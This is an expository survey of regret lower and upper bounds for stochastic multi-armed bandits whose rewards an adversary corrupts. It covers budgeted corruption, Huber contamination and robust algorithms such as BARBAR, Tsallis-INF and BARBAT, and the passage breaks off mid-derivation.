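# Lower bounds on regret for bandit learning with corrupted feedback

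## What is a bandit problem with corrupted feedback, and how is the loss measured?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner, usually an algorithm, picks one of K options and collects a reward, but does not see the rewards the other options would have given. The options are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine, and T is called the horizon. Because the learner gets information only from the arm it picks, it has to spend some rounds on arms that may be poor in order to find the good one. The resulting loss, called regret, is how much less reward the learner collects than it would have by playing the best arm in every round. A lower bound on regret is a proof that no learner can keep its regret below a certain amount on every problem it might face.

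In a bandit problem with corrupted feedback, someone tampers with the rewards before the learner sees them. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, using the example of click fraud. An advertising platform earns money when a visitor clicks, and it chooses which ad to show for each page view. Each ad is an arm, a click is a reward of 1, and the platform does not know the click rates. A competitor's bot runs searches that bring up one particular ad and never clicks on it. This lowers the ad's observed click rate, so the platform shows it less often and the competitor's ad takes its place. Most of the traffic is still genuine, so the model assumes that rewards follow fixed distributions, apart from a limited amount of tampering.

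### Arms, gaps and regret

Each arm a has a reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know. Write μ* for the largest of these means. The gap of arm a is

Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a),

and Δ on its own stands for the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. One particular set of K distributions is an instance. If the learner picks arm aₜ in round t, and rₜ(a) is the true reward of arm a in that round, the regret is

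R = maxₐ Σₜ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)].

This is a random quantity, because it depends on the draws of the rewards and on any coin flips the learner makes. The pseudo-regret takes the expectation first and the maximum afterwards:

R̄ = maxₐ E Σₜ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)] = Σₐ Δ(a) · E[Nₐ(T)],

where Nₐ(T) is the number of rounds in which the learner picks arm a. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the second form in one step, from the fact that the expected reward of a round, given the arm, is that arm's mean. It is the more useful form, since it turns a question about earnings into a question about counting: how often must a learner pick each bad arm?

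Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret. Lykouris and colleagues point out that it can offset heavy losses in some runs with lucky runs in which the learner beats every fixed arm. This does not weaken a lower bound, because any lower bound on pseudo-regret also holds for expected regret. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead define pseudo-regret as Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)], without taking an expectation, and bound it with high probability.

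### The adversary and its budget

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, each round runs as follows.

1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Chance draws a true reward rₜ(a) for every arm.
3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces each rₜ(a) by a reward r′ₜ(a) of its own, again between 0 and 1.
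4. The learner draws an arm aₜ according to its probabilities and sees r′ₜ(aₜ).

The corruption budget C limits the largest change in each round, summed over the rounds:

Σₜ maxₐ |r′ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C.

Changing all K rewards in a round therefore adds no more to the sum than changing one of them by the same amount. A single round adds at most 1. When rewards are clicks, every change flips a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, so the sum is the number of rounds with tampering.

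The corruption rate is ε = C/T, so a budget of C = 5,000 over T = 100,000 rounds is a rate of 5%. Gupta and colleagues also consider an adversary who can corrupt each round independently with a fixed probability, for a total of about εT. An adversary with a budget can use all of it in the opening rounds, when the learner knows least, while one who works at a fixed rate has to spread the corruption out.

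Swap steps 3 and 4 and the problem changes a good deal. In corruption after the choice, the learner picks its arm, the adversary sees the arm and its reward, and only then alters that one reward. The budget now counts changes to the played arm alone:

Σₜ |r′ₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ)| ≤ C.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) both use this definition. For the same alterations, it never gives a larger total than the other formula, but Wang and colleagues show that this does not make the adversary milder. Suppose the adversary wants the best arm to look poor. If it sees the learner's choice first, it needs to alter rewards only in rounds when the learner plays that arm, and against some learners the number of such rounds is only of order log T. If it has to move first, it must alter that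 arm's reward in every round, which brings the total to order T. Picking arms at random, a common defence, protects the learner only while the adversary cannot see which arm was drawn.

Which order is realistic depends on the application. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues for corruption after the choice using the example of a malicious user of a recommendation system, who sees the recommendation before giving false feedback on it. Click fraud seems to fit this order too, since the bot declines to click an ad only after the ad is shown, although the example was first used to motivate corruption before the choice. Corruption before the choice fits cases where the attacker doesn't see individual decisions, such as when a rival has already posted a batch of fake reviews before the platform picks a restaurant.

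The field has not settled on names for the types of corruption. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses the terms "weak" and "strong" corruption. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) uses "oblivious" and "targeted" attacks, and *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) uses the same two words.

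| Source | Corruption before the choice | Corruption after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Di and Gu | weak | strong |
| *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* | weak attack | strong attack |
| Wang and colleagues | medium adversary; "corruption" | strong adversary; "attack" |
| Yang and colleagues | oblivious | targeted |
| Ito | oblivious | targeted |

The "oblivious" adversary in the table can react to every past choice but cannot see the current one. Elsewhere in online learning theory, the term means an adversary that fixes all its moves before the first round. Wang and colleagues call that adversary "weak", so they call one that sees only past choices "medium".

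### Clean rewards or corrupted rewards

Once r and r′ differ, there are two regrets to choose from. The clean-reward regret uses the true rewards r, as in the formulas for R and R̄. The corrupted-reward regret puts r′ in their place. Against any fixed arm a, the corrupted version exceeds the clean one by

Σₜ [r′ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)] − Σₜ [r′ₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ)].

Each of these sums contains one arm's change per round, and that change is no larger than the amount the round adds to the total corruption, which is at most C. Neither sum can therefore exceed C in absolute value, so the difference is at most 2C for every arm a, and the two maxima over a also differ by at most 2C. If the adversary acts after the learner chooses, the bound drops to C, because the two changes cancel in rounds when the learner plays arm a, and arm a keeps its true reward in all other rounds.

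The choice of regret measure depends on whether the corruption changes the rewards the learner receives or only the rewards it observes. For click fraud and fake reviews, Gupta and colleagues argue that the learner should aim to do well on the genuine data, because the false data don't matter in themselves. Ito makes the same distinction and recommends measuring regret with corrupted rewards when the corruption changes the actual consequences. Yang and colleagues give the example of a denial-of-service attack on network routing, where the attacker detects which path the packets take and floods it with dummy traffic, delaying everyone who uses that path. Such corruption need not be malicious. Lykouris and colleagues mention a restaurant that is less pleasant for a while because of construction next door. Yang and colleagues use a mixed measure that compares the learner's corrupted rewards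 with the best arm's original rewards.

A 2C difference between clean-reward and corrupted-reward regret doesn't matter in a bound that already contains a term of order C, but it can change the result in other bounds. Gupta and colleagues note that Exp3, an algorithm built for arbitrary reward sequences, keeps corrupted-reward regret to order √T at any level of corruption, whereas clean-reward regret of order C is unavoidable. In the example that shows the latter, Exp3 has high regret in the uncorrupted rounds but offsets it in the corrupted rounds, where it beats the best arm as measured by the altered rewards. Comparing theorems from different papers therefore requires converting them to the same measure. Lykouris and colleagues and Ito measure regret with corrupted rewards, while Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Di and Gu use clean ones.

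### How to prove that every learner must lose

A lower bound on regret must hold for every algorithm, whereas an upper bound can come from analysing just one. The proof of a lower bound therefore can't depend on how a particular algorithm works, but it can use the learner's reliance on feedback alone. If two instances have different best arms but produce nearly the same feedback, the learner will behave nearly the same way on both, so choices that work well on one will incur regret on the other.

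The usual measure of how alike two distributions P and Q are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

the average evidence that one observation from P gives against Q. It is zero only if the two are identical, and it adds up over independent observations, so that n of them carry n times the divergence of one. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, proves that any rule for deciding between P and Q after n observations errs, in at least one of the two cases, with probability at least

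¼ · exp(−n · KL(P, Q)).

For two normal distributions with means Δ apart and standard deviation σ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). For coins whose chances of heads are near one half, it is also of order Δ². The error therefore stays large until n reaches the order of 1/Δ². The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives this slightly differently. After n flips, the probability of any event differs by at most 2Δ√n between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability ½ + Δ. So with fewer than 1/(16Δ²) flips, no rule can identify the coin correctly 99% of the time in both cases.

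Suppose a restaurant satisfies either 60% or 50% of its guests, and a platform wants to know which, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.0201. The lower bound on the error falls to 1% when exp(−0.0201 n) = 0.04, so the platform needs at least 160 visits. If the choice is between 51% and 50%, the divergence drops to 0.0002 and the platform needs at least about 16,100 visits, roughly a hundred times as many for a gap one tenth the size.

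As long as the learner cannot tell which of two arms is better, it picks the wrong one in a constant fraction of the rounds on at least one of the two instances, and each wrong pick adds Δ to the regret. This phase lasts on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, so it adds on the order of 1/Δ to the regret.

An adversary can give the 60% restaurant's reviews the same distribution as a 50% restaurant's by changing one in six of its positive reviews to negative. The divergence is then zero, so no number of visits can distinguish the two. This takes an average of 0.1 changed reviews per visit, which equals the gap between the two satisfaction rates. Hard instances for corrupted feedback build on this construction.

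### The bounds without corruption

Two classical results are the baseline for measuring how much regret corruption adds. One is a minimax lower bound, by which every learner has some instance with K arms where its regret over T rounds is at least of order √(KT). Garivier and colleagues give the bound with an explicit constant, as (1/20) · min{√(KT), T}. In the hard instance from *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), every arm is a fair coin except one, whose mean is ½ + √(K/T).

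To explain that gap, we can consider the same platform with K = 10 restaurants and T = 100,000 recommendations. Up to constants and logarithms, each restaurant requires 1/Δ² observations, so finding the single better one takes about K/Δ² rounds, each adding about Δ to the regret.

- With a gap of 0.1, the search is over after 1,000 rounds and has cost 100.
- With a gap of 0.001, the search would need ten million rounds. The platform never finds the better restaurant, but 100,000 mistakes at 0.001 apiece also cost only 100.
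- With a gap of 0.01, the search takes up the whole horizon, and the loss is 1,000.

In general the loss is about the smaller of ΔT and K/Δ. A wide gap Δ is easy to detect, and missing a narrow one adds little loss per round. The loss is therefore largest near Δ = √(K/T), where both expressions equal √(KT).

The factor K in this argument needs a separate proof, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives. It starts with an instance in which all arms are fair coins. The learner has only T picks, so at least two thirds of the arms receive no more than 3T/K picks each on average. If the mean of one of these arms is raised by Δ, a small multiple of √(K/T), the learner picks that arm too rarely to detect the change and continues to pick it rarely. If the raised arm is chosen at random, the learner picks a wrong arm with probability at least 1/12 in every round, so its expected regret is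 at least ΔT/12.

The minimax bound concerns an instance tailored to K and T. It gives no information about a platform whose restaurants happen to lie 0.1 apart. A bound for a given instance runs into an awkward obstacle, namely the learner that always picks arm 1. Whenever arm 1 is the best, that learner has no regret at all. The usual remedy is to consider only consistent learners, those whose regret without corruption grows more slowly than any power of T on every instance. For them Garivier and colleagues reprove in a few lines a classical result that goes back to Lai and Robbins: as T grows, the expected number of picks of an inferior arm a is at least about

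ln T / KL(a),

where KL(a) is the smallest divergence between the distribution of arm a and any permitted distribution with a mean above μ*.

The proof applies the two-instance argument to a mistake that adds more regret. The second instance alters arm a just enough to make it the best arm and leaves the others unchanged. A consistent learner must pick a almost always on the altered instance and almost never on the original. Overlooking a on the altered instance adds regret of order T, so a learner with regret below T^α can make that mistake with probability at most about T^(α−1). Since the error probability is at least ¼ · exp(−n · KL) after n observations of arm a, the learner needs about (1 − α) ln T / KL observations, where α can be arbitrarily small. KL(a) is typically of order Δ(a)², so the learner picks arm a about log T/Δ(a)² times and loses Δ(a) each time. Summing the resulting log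 T/Δ(a) over all inferior arms gives the instance-dependent bound.

The logarithmic bound holds only in the limit, which can take a very large number of rounds to approach. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a standard randomised algorithm, on six arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05, similar to click rates. Its regret rose almost linearly at first, while the arms were still hard to tell apart, and the logarithmic bound described the regret only at extremely long horizons.

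Without corruption, simple algorithms come close to both bounds. Successive Elimination plays all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its confidence interval lies wholly below another's. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(KT log T) on any instance, and at most of order log T/Δ(a) per inferior arm. However, Lykouris and colleagues observe that an adversary can make such an algorithm permanently discard the best arm by corrupting only the first O(log T) rounds.

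## Why must every learner lose about as much as is corrupted?

A learner more careful than Successive Elimination can avoid permanently discarding the best arm. But when the adversary corrupts rewards before the learner chooses an arm, every learner has regret of order C on at least one instance, measured on the clean rewards. The adversary can force this loss just by making the arms look alike until its budget runs out.

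### Two arms that look the same

Lykouris and colleagues use two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary changes the good arm's reward from 1 to 0, which uses one unit of budget. Both arms now give 0, so the learner can only guess which is better. It guesses wrong about half the time and loses about C/2.

The proof compares two instances, one in which arm 1 is the good arm and one in which arm 2 is. In both, the learner sees only zeros for C rounds, so it picks arm 1 the same number of times on average, n. In expectation, it therefore loses n if arm 2 is the good arm and C − n if arm 1 is. The two losses add up to C, so at least one of them is C/2 or more. The learner may find the good arm as soon as the corruption budget runs out, but it cannot recover what it has lost, because no arm has a higher true mean than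 the best arm.

Gupta and colleagues start from the same two arms, but their adversary swaps the two rewards with probability ½ in each round. Each arm then gives a reward of 1 half the time, whichever arm is the good one. A swap changes both rewards by 1, but the budget counts only the largest change in a round, so the adversary uses ½ of a unit per round on average and can continue for 2C rounds. On one of the two instances, the learner then picks the wrong arm at least C times on average, so the loss is C rather than C/2. The number of swaps is random. With C = 1,000, there will be about 1,000 swaps in 2,000 rounds, give or take about 22. An adversary that must never exceed its budget can plan for 1,800 rounds instead and still force a loss of about 900.

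Adding more arms changes the bound little. If one of K arms is good and every arm returns a reward of 0 for C rounds, the same argument gives a loss of C(1 − 1/K) on at least one of the K instances. This loss is between C/2 and C for any K ≥ 2.

Gupta and colleagues note that the bound holds even if the learner knows C. The two instances have the same budget and the same schedule of corruption, so a learner who knew both would still not know which arm the adversary was suppressing. It would know that the early rounds provide no evidence, but it would still have to pick an arm in each of them. Seeing the rewards of all the arms in those rounds would not help either, because they all look alike. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the proof also assumes nothing about how well the learner does on clean feedback. The logarithmic bound without corruption, by contrast, applies only to consistent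 learners.

### Hiding a gap of any size

A gap of 1 is an extreme case, but the loss is about the same for most smaller gaps. To hide a gap Δ, the adversary lowers the better arm's mean by Δ, as in the example of the 60% restaurant. With clicks or reviews this costs Δ per round on average, so the budget lasts C/Δ rounds. On one of the two instances the learner is wrong in at least half of those rounds, and each mistake costs it Δ:

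½ · (C/Δ) · Δ = C/2.

The gap cancels. A gap one tenth the size stays hidden for ten times as long, but each mistake costs a tenth as much.

This stops working once C/Δ exceeds the horizon, which happens when Δ is below C/T. The adversary can then hide the gap in all T rounds without using up its budget, and the learner loses about ΔT/2. Both cases fit in one formula:

loss ≈ ½ · min(C, ΔT).

Suppose a platform recommends one of two restaurants T = 1,000,000 times, and a rival can corrupt C = 1,000 reviews. The threshold C/T is 0.001.

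| Gap | Rounds in which the gap is hidden | Budget used | Wrong picks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 500 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 250 |

At a gap of 0.0005, the rival has half its budget left at the end but can't use it to force a larger loss, because a platform that flips a fair coin for every recommendation loses ΔT/2 = 250 whatever the reviews are. At the two larger gaps, the rival could double the loss to 1,000 by moving both arms towards the midpoint, as the random swaps do, because this halves the budget it needs per round.

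If the corruption budget is a fixed share ε of the horizon T, an adversary can hide any gap below ε for all T rounds, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

### Counting altered rounds instead

The calculation depends on how the budget is measured. Some papers define C as the number of rounds in which the adversary changes anything, regardless of the size of the change. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) does this for bandits in which the learner sees some information about each round before choosing. The adversary marks up to C rounds in advance and can set their rewards as it likes.

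When the feedback is clicks, the two definitions coincide, and the adversary still needs to tamper with only a fraction of the rounds roughly equal to the gap.

When rewards are fixed, the loss shrinks with the gap. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.52 and the other always gives 0.50. An adversary that lowers the better arm's reward to 0.50 must do so in every round, because a single reward of 0.52 would reveal which arm is better. Each round uses a full unit of budget, however small the gap, so the budget lasts C rounds instead of C/Δ, and the loss is CΔ/2. With C = 1,000, the three gaps in the table now give losses of 100, 10 and 0.25. Random swaps alter only half the rounds, which doubles these losses but leaves them proportional to the gap.

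The worst case is still of order C, since a gap of 1 gives the same loss under either definition. An altered round adds at most 1 to the total change, so any upper bound in terms of total change also holds with the number of altered rounds in its place. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) uses a third definition, which measures corruption by the shift in an arm's mean. Hiding a gap Δ then takes exactly Δ of corruption per round, whether rewards are fixed or random.

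### How BARBAR contains a burst of corruption

Ideally, a learner's loss would be at most order C plus what it would have lost on clean feedback. The algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues published with the model has a much weaker guarantee. It runs several copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel and uses the more cautious copies only rarely. A copy used with probability 1/C meets about one unit of corruption on average, so its eliminations are reliable, and they override those of the faster copies. But the resulting regret bound multiplies C by K and by the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms. With ten arms, nine of them 0.1 below the best, C is multiplied by 900, before logarithms.

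Gupta and colleagues removed the dependence on the gaps with an algorithm called BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"). It runs in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last.

1. At the start of an epoch, BARBAR has an estimated gap for each arm, based on the previous epoch.
2. It picks arms at random, in proportions that give each arm about λ/(estimated gap)² picks, where λ is a logarithmic factor.
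3. At the end, it estimates the gaps afresh from the rewards of this epoch alone. In epoch m it raises any estimate below 2⁻ᵐ to 2⁻ᵐ, so that no arm can claim an unlimited number of picks in the next epoch.

Because the learner picks arms at random, an arm that gets 1% of the picks in an epoch also receives, on average, only 1% of the corruption aimed at it. A total corruption of Cₘ in an epoch of Nₘ rounds can shift any arm's average reward by only about Cₘ/Nₘ, however rarely the learner picks that arm. (The proof allows for twice this amount, plus sampling error.) This protection requires the adversary to choose the corruption before it sees the learner's pick. If it sees the pick first, a loss of order KC is unavoidable.

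BARBAR also recovers from its mistakes. It never discards an arm, and since no estimated gap is much above 1, even the arm that looks worst gets about λ picks in every epoch. Past corruption affects the current epoch only by changing how many picks each arm gets. In the proof, the effect of a burst of corruption on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of 8 each epoch, while the maximum number of picks per arm grows by a factor of 4. The damage therefore halves each epoch, and its sum over all later epochs is of the same order as the burst itself.

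That is the damage for one arm, and there are K of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of BARBAR is at most of order

KC + Σₐ (log T/Δ(a)) · log(K log T/δ).

An example from Gupta and colleagues shows that BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its regret bound. One arm always pays 1 and the rest pay 0. After a number of clean epochs, BARBAR gives the good arm nearly all its picks. The adversary then waits for an epoch whose length is about C and sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout. All K arms look equally good, so every estimated gap drops to the minimum. In the next epoch, BARBAR gives each arm as many picks as it would normally give to the best one alone, which makes the epoch about K times longer than it would have been. Each of the K − 1 bad arms gets at least about C picks, for a loss of at least about (K − 1)C.

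The factor of K matters in practice if K is large. With ten restaurants and 100,000 recommendations, the minimax regret without corruption is of order 1,000. A corruption term of KC reaches that level at C = 100, or 0.1% of the rounds, while a term of C reaches it only at C = 1,000, or 1%. These figures omit large constants. With the value of λ in the proof and δ = 0.01, BARBAR's first epoch would take about 120,000 rounds, which is longer than the horizon.

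### Removing the factor K and the extra logarithm

Gupta and colleagues left open whether the difference between the lower bound of C and their upper bound of KC can be closed, and gave several special cases in which the factor K disappears. If the learner knows C, it can make every epoch at least of order C long by picking the apparent best arm more often, so that even the whole corruption budget cannot distort an epoch much. If it knows the mean of the best arm, it can use that mean in its gap estimates and keep any estimate from falling by more than half from one epoch to the next.

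The halving rule turned out to work in general. *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021) uses it in a variant called CBARBAR, which also gives extra picks to the apparent best arm. Halving an estimated gap quadruples the number of picks, so an epoch can be at most four times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does. This brings the corruption term down to order C without prior knowledge of C or the means. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Liu, Li and Li, 2021), from the same month, also removed the factor K. It is mainly about teams of learners that share their data, but it presents the single-learner case as an answer to the open question.

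BARBAR and CBARBAR both have a second logarithm in the part of the bound that doesn't depend on C. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, so this logarithm noticeably increases the bound even when nobody tampers with the feedback. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018), whose 2021 journal version covers corruption, had already avoided both this logarithm and the factor K. Its algorithm has no epochs. In each round it picks an arm with a probability that falls with the square of the arm's estimated shortfall behind the leading arm. With clean feedback, this probability is about 1/(Δ(a)²t) in round t, which adds up to log T/Δ(a)² picks over the whole horizon and matches the classical lower bound up to a constant.

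The proof that this survives corruption compares two estimates of the corrupted-reward regret. Corruption can push it at most 2C below Σₐ Δ(a) · E[Nₐ(T)], so it grows in proportion to the number of bad picks, less 2C. The design of the algorithm also gives an upper limit, which grows only with the square root of the probability of a bad pick. Both can be true only if bad picks are rare. The resulting corrupted-reward regret is at most of order

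S + √(C · S), where S = Σₐ log T/Δ(a).

When C is much larger than S, this is much less than C. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns clean rewards, because converting to clean rewards adds up to 2C. Since √(C · S) never exceeds the larger of C and S, the clean-reward regret is of order C + S, which matches the two lower bounds combined, up to constants, when rewards are not close to 0 or 1. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, later replaced log T with a smaller logarithm. For two arms 0.02 apart and a million rounds, this lowers the value from about 13.8 to about 6.0.

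Researchers kept looking for alternatives to Tsallis-INF for two reasons. The first is that its analysis assumes a single best arm. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that this assumption was unnecessary, and Jin, Liu and Luo later obtained the same order of regret without it. The second is that the algorithm solves a small optimisation problem in every round. Zimmert and Seldin report that a few steps of Newton's method are enough, but Liu, Wang and Fang object that the precision needed grows with T. The computation seems modest for a choice among K separate arms, but Xu and Li also consider learners that pick a whole set of arms at once, such as the links of a network, for which the optimisation can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

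Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, went back to epochs and fixed their lengths in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, picks the other arms as many times as BARBAR would and spends the rest of the epoch on the apparent best arm. The adversary can no longer stretch an epoch, but it might trick BARBAT into spending most of one on a bad arm. Unlucky samples could do the same, so Hu and Chen tighten the confidence level as the epochs grow, which keeps the expected loss from such samples to about 1 per epoch. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, had also used fixed lengths, but according to Hu and Chen, the resulting bound uses the smallest gap for every arm.

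Hu and Chen present BARBAT as the solution to the open question about K. But CBARBAR already had a corruption term of order C four years earlier, so BARBAT's more important contributions are that it does not need to know T and that it extends to learners that share data or update only in batches. Its bound keeps the second logarithm, and Hu and Chen leave removing it to future work. Liu, Wang and Fang removed it from the bound for SAMBA, a simple algorithm that stores one probability per arm and adjusts these slightly after each reward. The table gives the clean-reward bounds up to constants and factors of log K.

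| Algorithm | Corruption term | Remaining terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel elimination (Lykouris and colleagues) | KC · Σₐ log²T/Δ(a) | Σₐ log²T/Δ(a) |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | KC | Σₐ log²T/Δ(a) |
| CBARBAR (Xu and Li) | C | Σₐ log²T/Δ(a) |
| *Tsallis-INF* | C | Σₐ log T/Δ(a) |
| BARBAT (Hu and Chen) | C | Σₐ log²T/Δ(a) + K log²(1/Δ)/Δ |
| SAMBA (Liu, Wang and Fang) | C/Δ | K log T/Δ |

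SAMBA's single-logarithm guarantee holds only if the size of the nudges is below Δ/(μ* − Δ), so the learner has to know something about the smallest gap in advance. Liu, Wang and Fang call the bound asymptotically optimal, which is accurate if the gap stays fixed while C and T grow. For small gaps, however, C/Δ is far above the loss that hiding the gap can force. With C = 1,000, a gap of 0.02 and a million rounds, C/Δ is 50,000, but a learner that picked the worse of two arms in every round would lose only 20,000.

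## What happens when a fixed fraction of feedback is always corrupted?

When people rate things online, a share of them answer carelessly for as long as the ratings come in. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, study bandit algorithms for education and cite estimates that 2–30% of workers on the task marketplace Mechanical Turk give low-quality answers, even after screening for fraud. In survey data, the share of careless responses is most often 8–12%. With such corruption, the corrupted fraction ε stays the same however long the learner plays, so total corruption grows in proportion to T.

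The standard model for this is Huber contamination, after the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. Each time the learner picks an arm, chance decides what it sees. With probability 1 − ε it sees a draw from the arm's true distribution P, and with probability ε it sees a draw from some other distribution H. Its observations therefore follow

(1 − ε)P + εH.

The adversary can choose any H, including one with values far outside the range of the true rewards, and can use a different H for each arm and round. Since H may not have a mean, work on this model measures regret on the clean rewards.

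### Who picks the rounds?

A Huber adversary chooses the values of the corrupted observations, but not when they occur. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) studies this random model and also a stronger adversary, which Gupta and colleagues describe. The stronger adversary chooses which rounds to corrupt, but can never have corrupted more than a fraction ε of the rounds so far. Niss and Tewari apply the same limit to each arm separately, so that after n picks of an arm, at most εn of its observations are corrupted. The separate limits matter because a good learner picks a bad arm only about log T times, and an adversary that can predict those picks could corrupt all of them while staying within an overall limit.

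An adversary with a budget of C = εT can use all of it at the start. Under the prefix limit, corrupted rounds can never make up more than a fraction ε of the rounds so far, so with ε = 5% the first 19 rounds must be clean. The adversary can still hold back its corruptions and use them in a late burst, but by then the learner has many clean observations.

*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives a regression example that shows how much it matters which rounds are corrupted. Suppose an unknown number is either R or −R, and only a fraction ε of the rounds carry any information about it. Corrupting a fraction ε of all rounds at random spoils only a fraction ε of the informative ones. An adversary that chooses which rounds to corrupt can spoil every informative round, and then no method can tell R from −R.

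A Huber adversary gains no advantage from seeing the learner's choice first, because it can prepare a separate contaminating distribution H for each arm in advance.

### When two arms look the same

Let P be the true distribution of the better arm and Q that of the worse one. The adversary hides the difference completely if it can find H and H′ such that

(1 − ε)P + εH = (1 − ε)Q + εH′, or (1 − ε)(P − Q) = ε(H′ − H).

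The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. On the left of the second equation, the largest difference over all events is (1 − ε) · TV(P, Q). On the right it is at most ε. The two arms can therefore look the same only if

TV(P, Q) ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

This condition is also sufficient. The adversary puts H′ on the values that are more likely under P, and H on those that are more likely under Q, until the two mixtures match. This uses (1 − ε) · TV(P, Q) of the corruption probability ε for each arm, and the adversary puts the rest on the same values for both arms. At ε = ½ the threshold reaches 1, so any two arms can look the same, which is why all results on the model assume ε < ½.

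For yes/no rewards, the total variation distance equals the gap, so the Huber adversary can hide any gap up to ε/(1 − ε). Suppose it replaces one review in eleven for the restaurants that satisfy 60% and 50% of their guests, using negative reviews for the better restaurant and positive reviews for the other. Both then show 54.5% positive reviews. An adversary that can look at each review before changing it needs to alter only 5% of them to hide the same gap. The Huber adversary needs 9.1% because many of the reviews it replaces were already negative for the better restaurant or positive for the other.

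For normal (Gaussian) rewards with standard deviation σ, the distance is 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The hidden gap is then at most

h = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.28σ. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, derive the same threshold by a different route, through the median. (The version in their introduction has a misprint that makes it negative.)

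The adversary can hide a much larger gap between the arms if the learner knows only that the rewards have a finite variance. Suppose both arms nearly always give a reward of 0, but with a small probability t the better one gives a large reward a and the worse one gives −a. The total variation distance between their reward distributions is t. With t = ε/(1 − ε) and a chosen to give a standard deviation of σ, the gap between their mean rewards is 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which is of order √ε instead of ε. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the model to Q-learning, a method for environments whose state changes, and proves a lower bound of the same order. Its proof uses two problems, each with one state and one action, that produce identical contaminated rewards although their true values differ by order √ε.

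| Corruption rate ε | Largest hidden gap, yes/no rewards | Gaussian rewards | Any rewards with standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.025σ | 0.20σ |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.13σ | 0.47σ |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.28σ | 0.71σ |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.64σ | 1.15σ |
| 40% | 0.667 | 1.93σ | 2.83σ |

When the gap Δ is below the threshold, the adversary can hide it in every round, so the learner loses at least ΔT/2 on one of the two instances, just as it does against an adversary with enough budget to corrupt every round. This loss is largest when the gap is at the threshold. With yes/no rewards, ε = 10% and 100,000 rounds, it is about 5,600. For small ε, the largest loss is of order εT, as it is against an adversary with a budget of C = εT.

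### Gaps above the threshold

An ordinary elimination algorithm already achieves the order εT. Gupta and colleagues observe that, for rewards between 0 and 1, corruption at a constant rate amounts to shifting each arm's mean by at most ε. The algorithm may fail to separate two arms whose means differ by about ε, but then each wrong pick costs only about ε. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

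εT + Σₐ 1/Δ(a),

and the algorithm does not need to know ε.

If the gap exceeds the threshold, even the term εT disappears. Contamination cannot push the best arm's observed mean below (1 − ε)μ*, or another arm's above (1 − ε)μ(a) + ε. The observed gap is therefore at least

(1 − ε)Δ(a) − ε,

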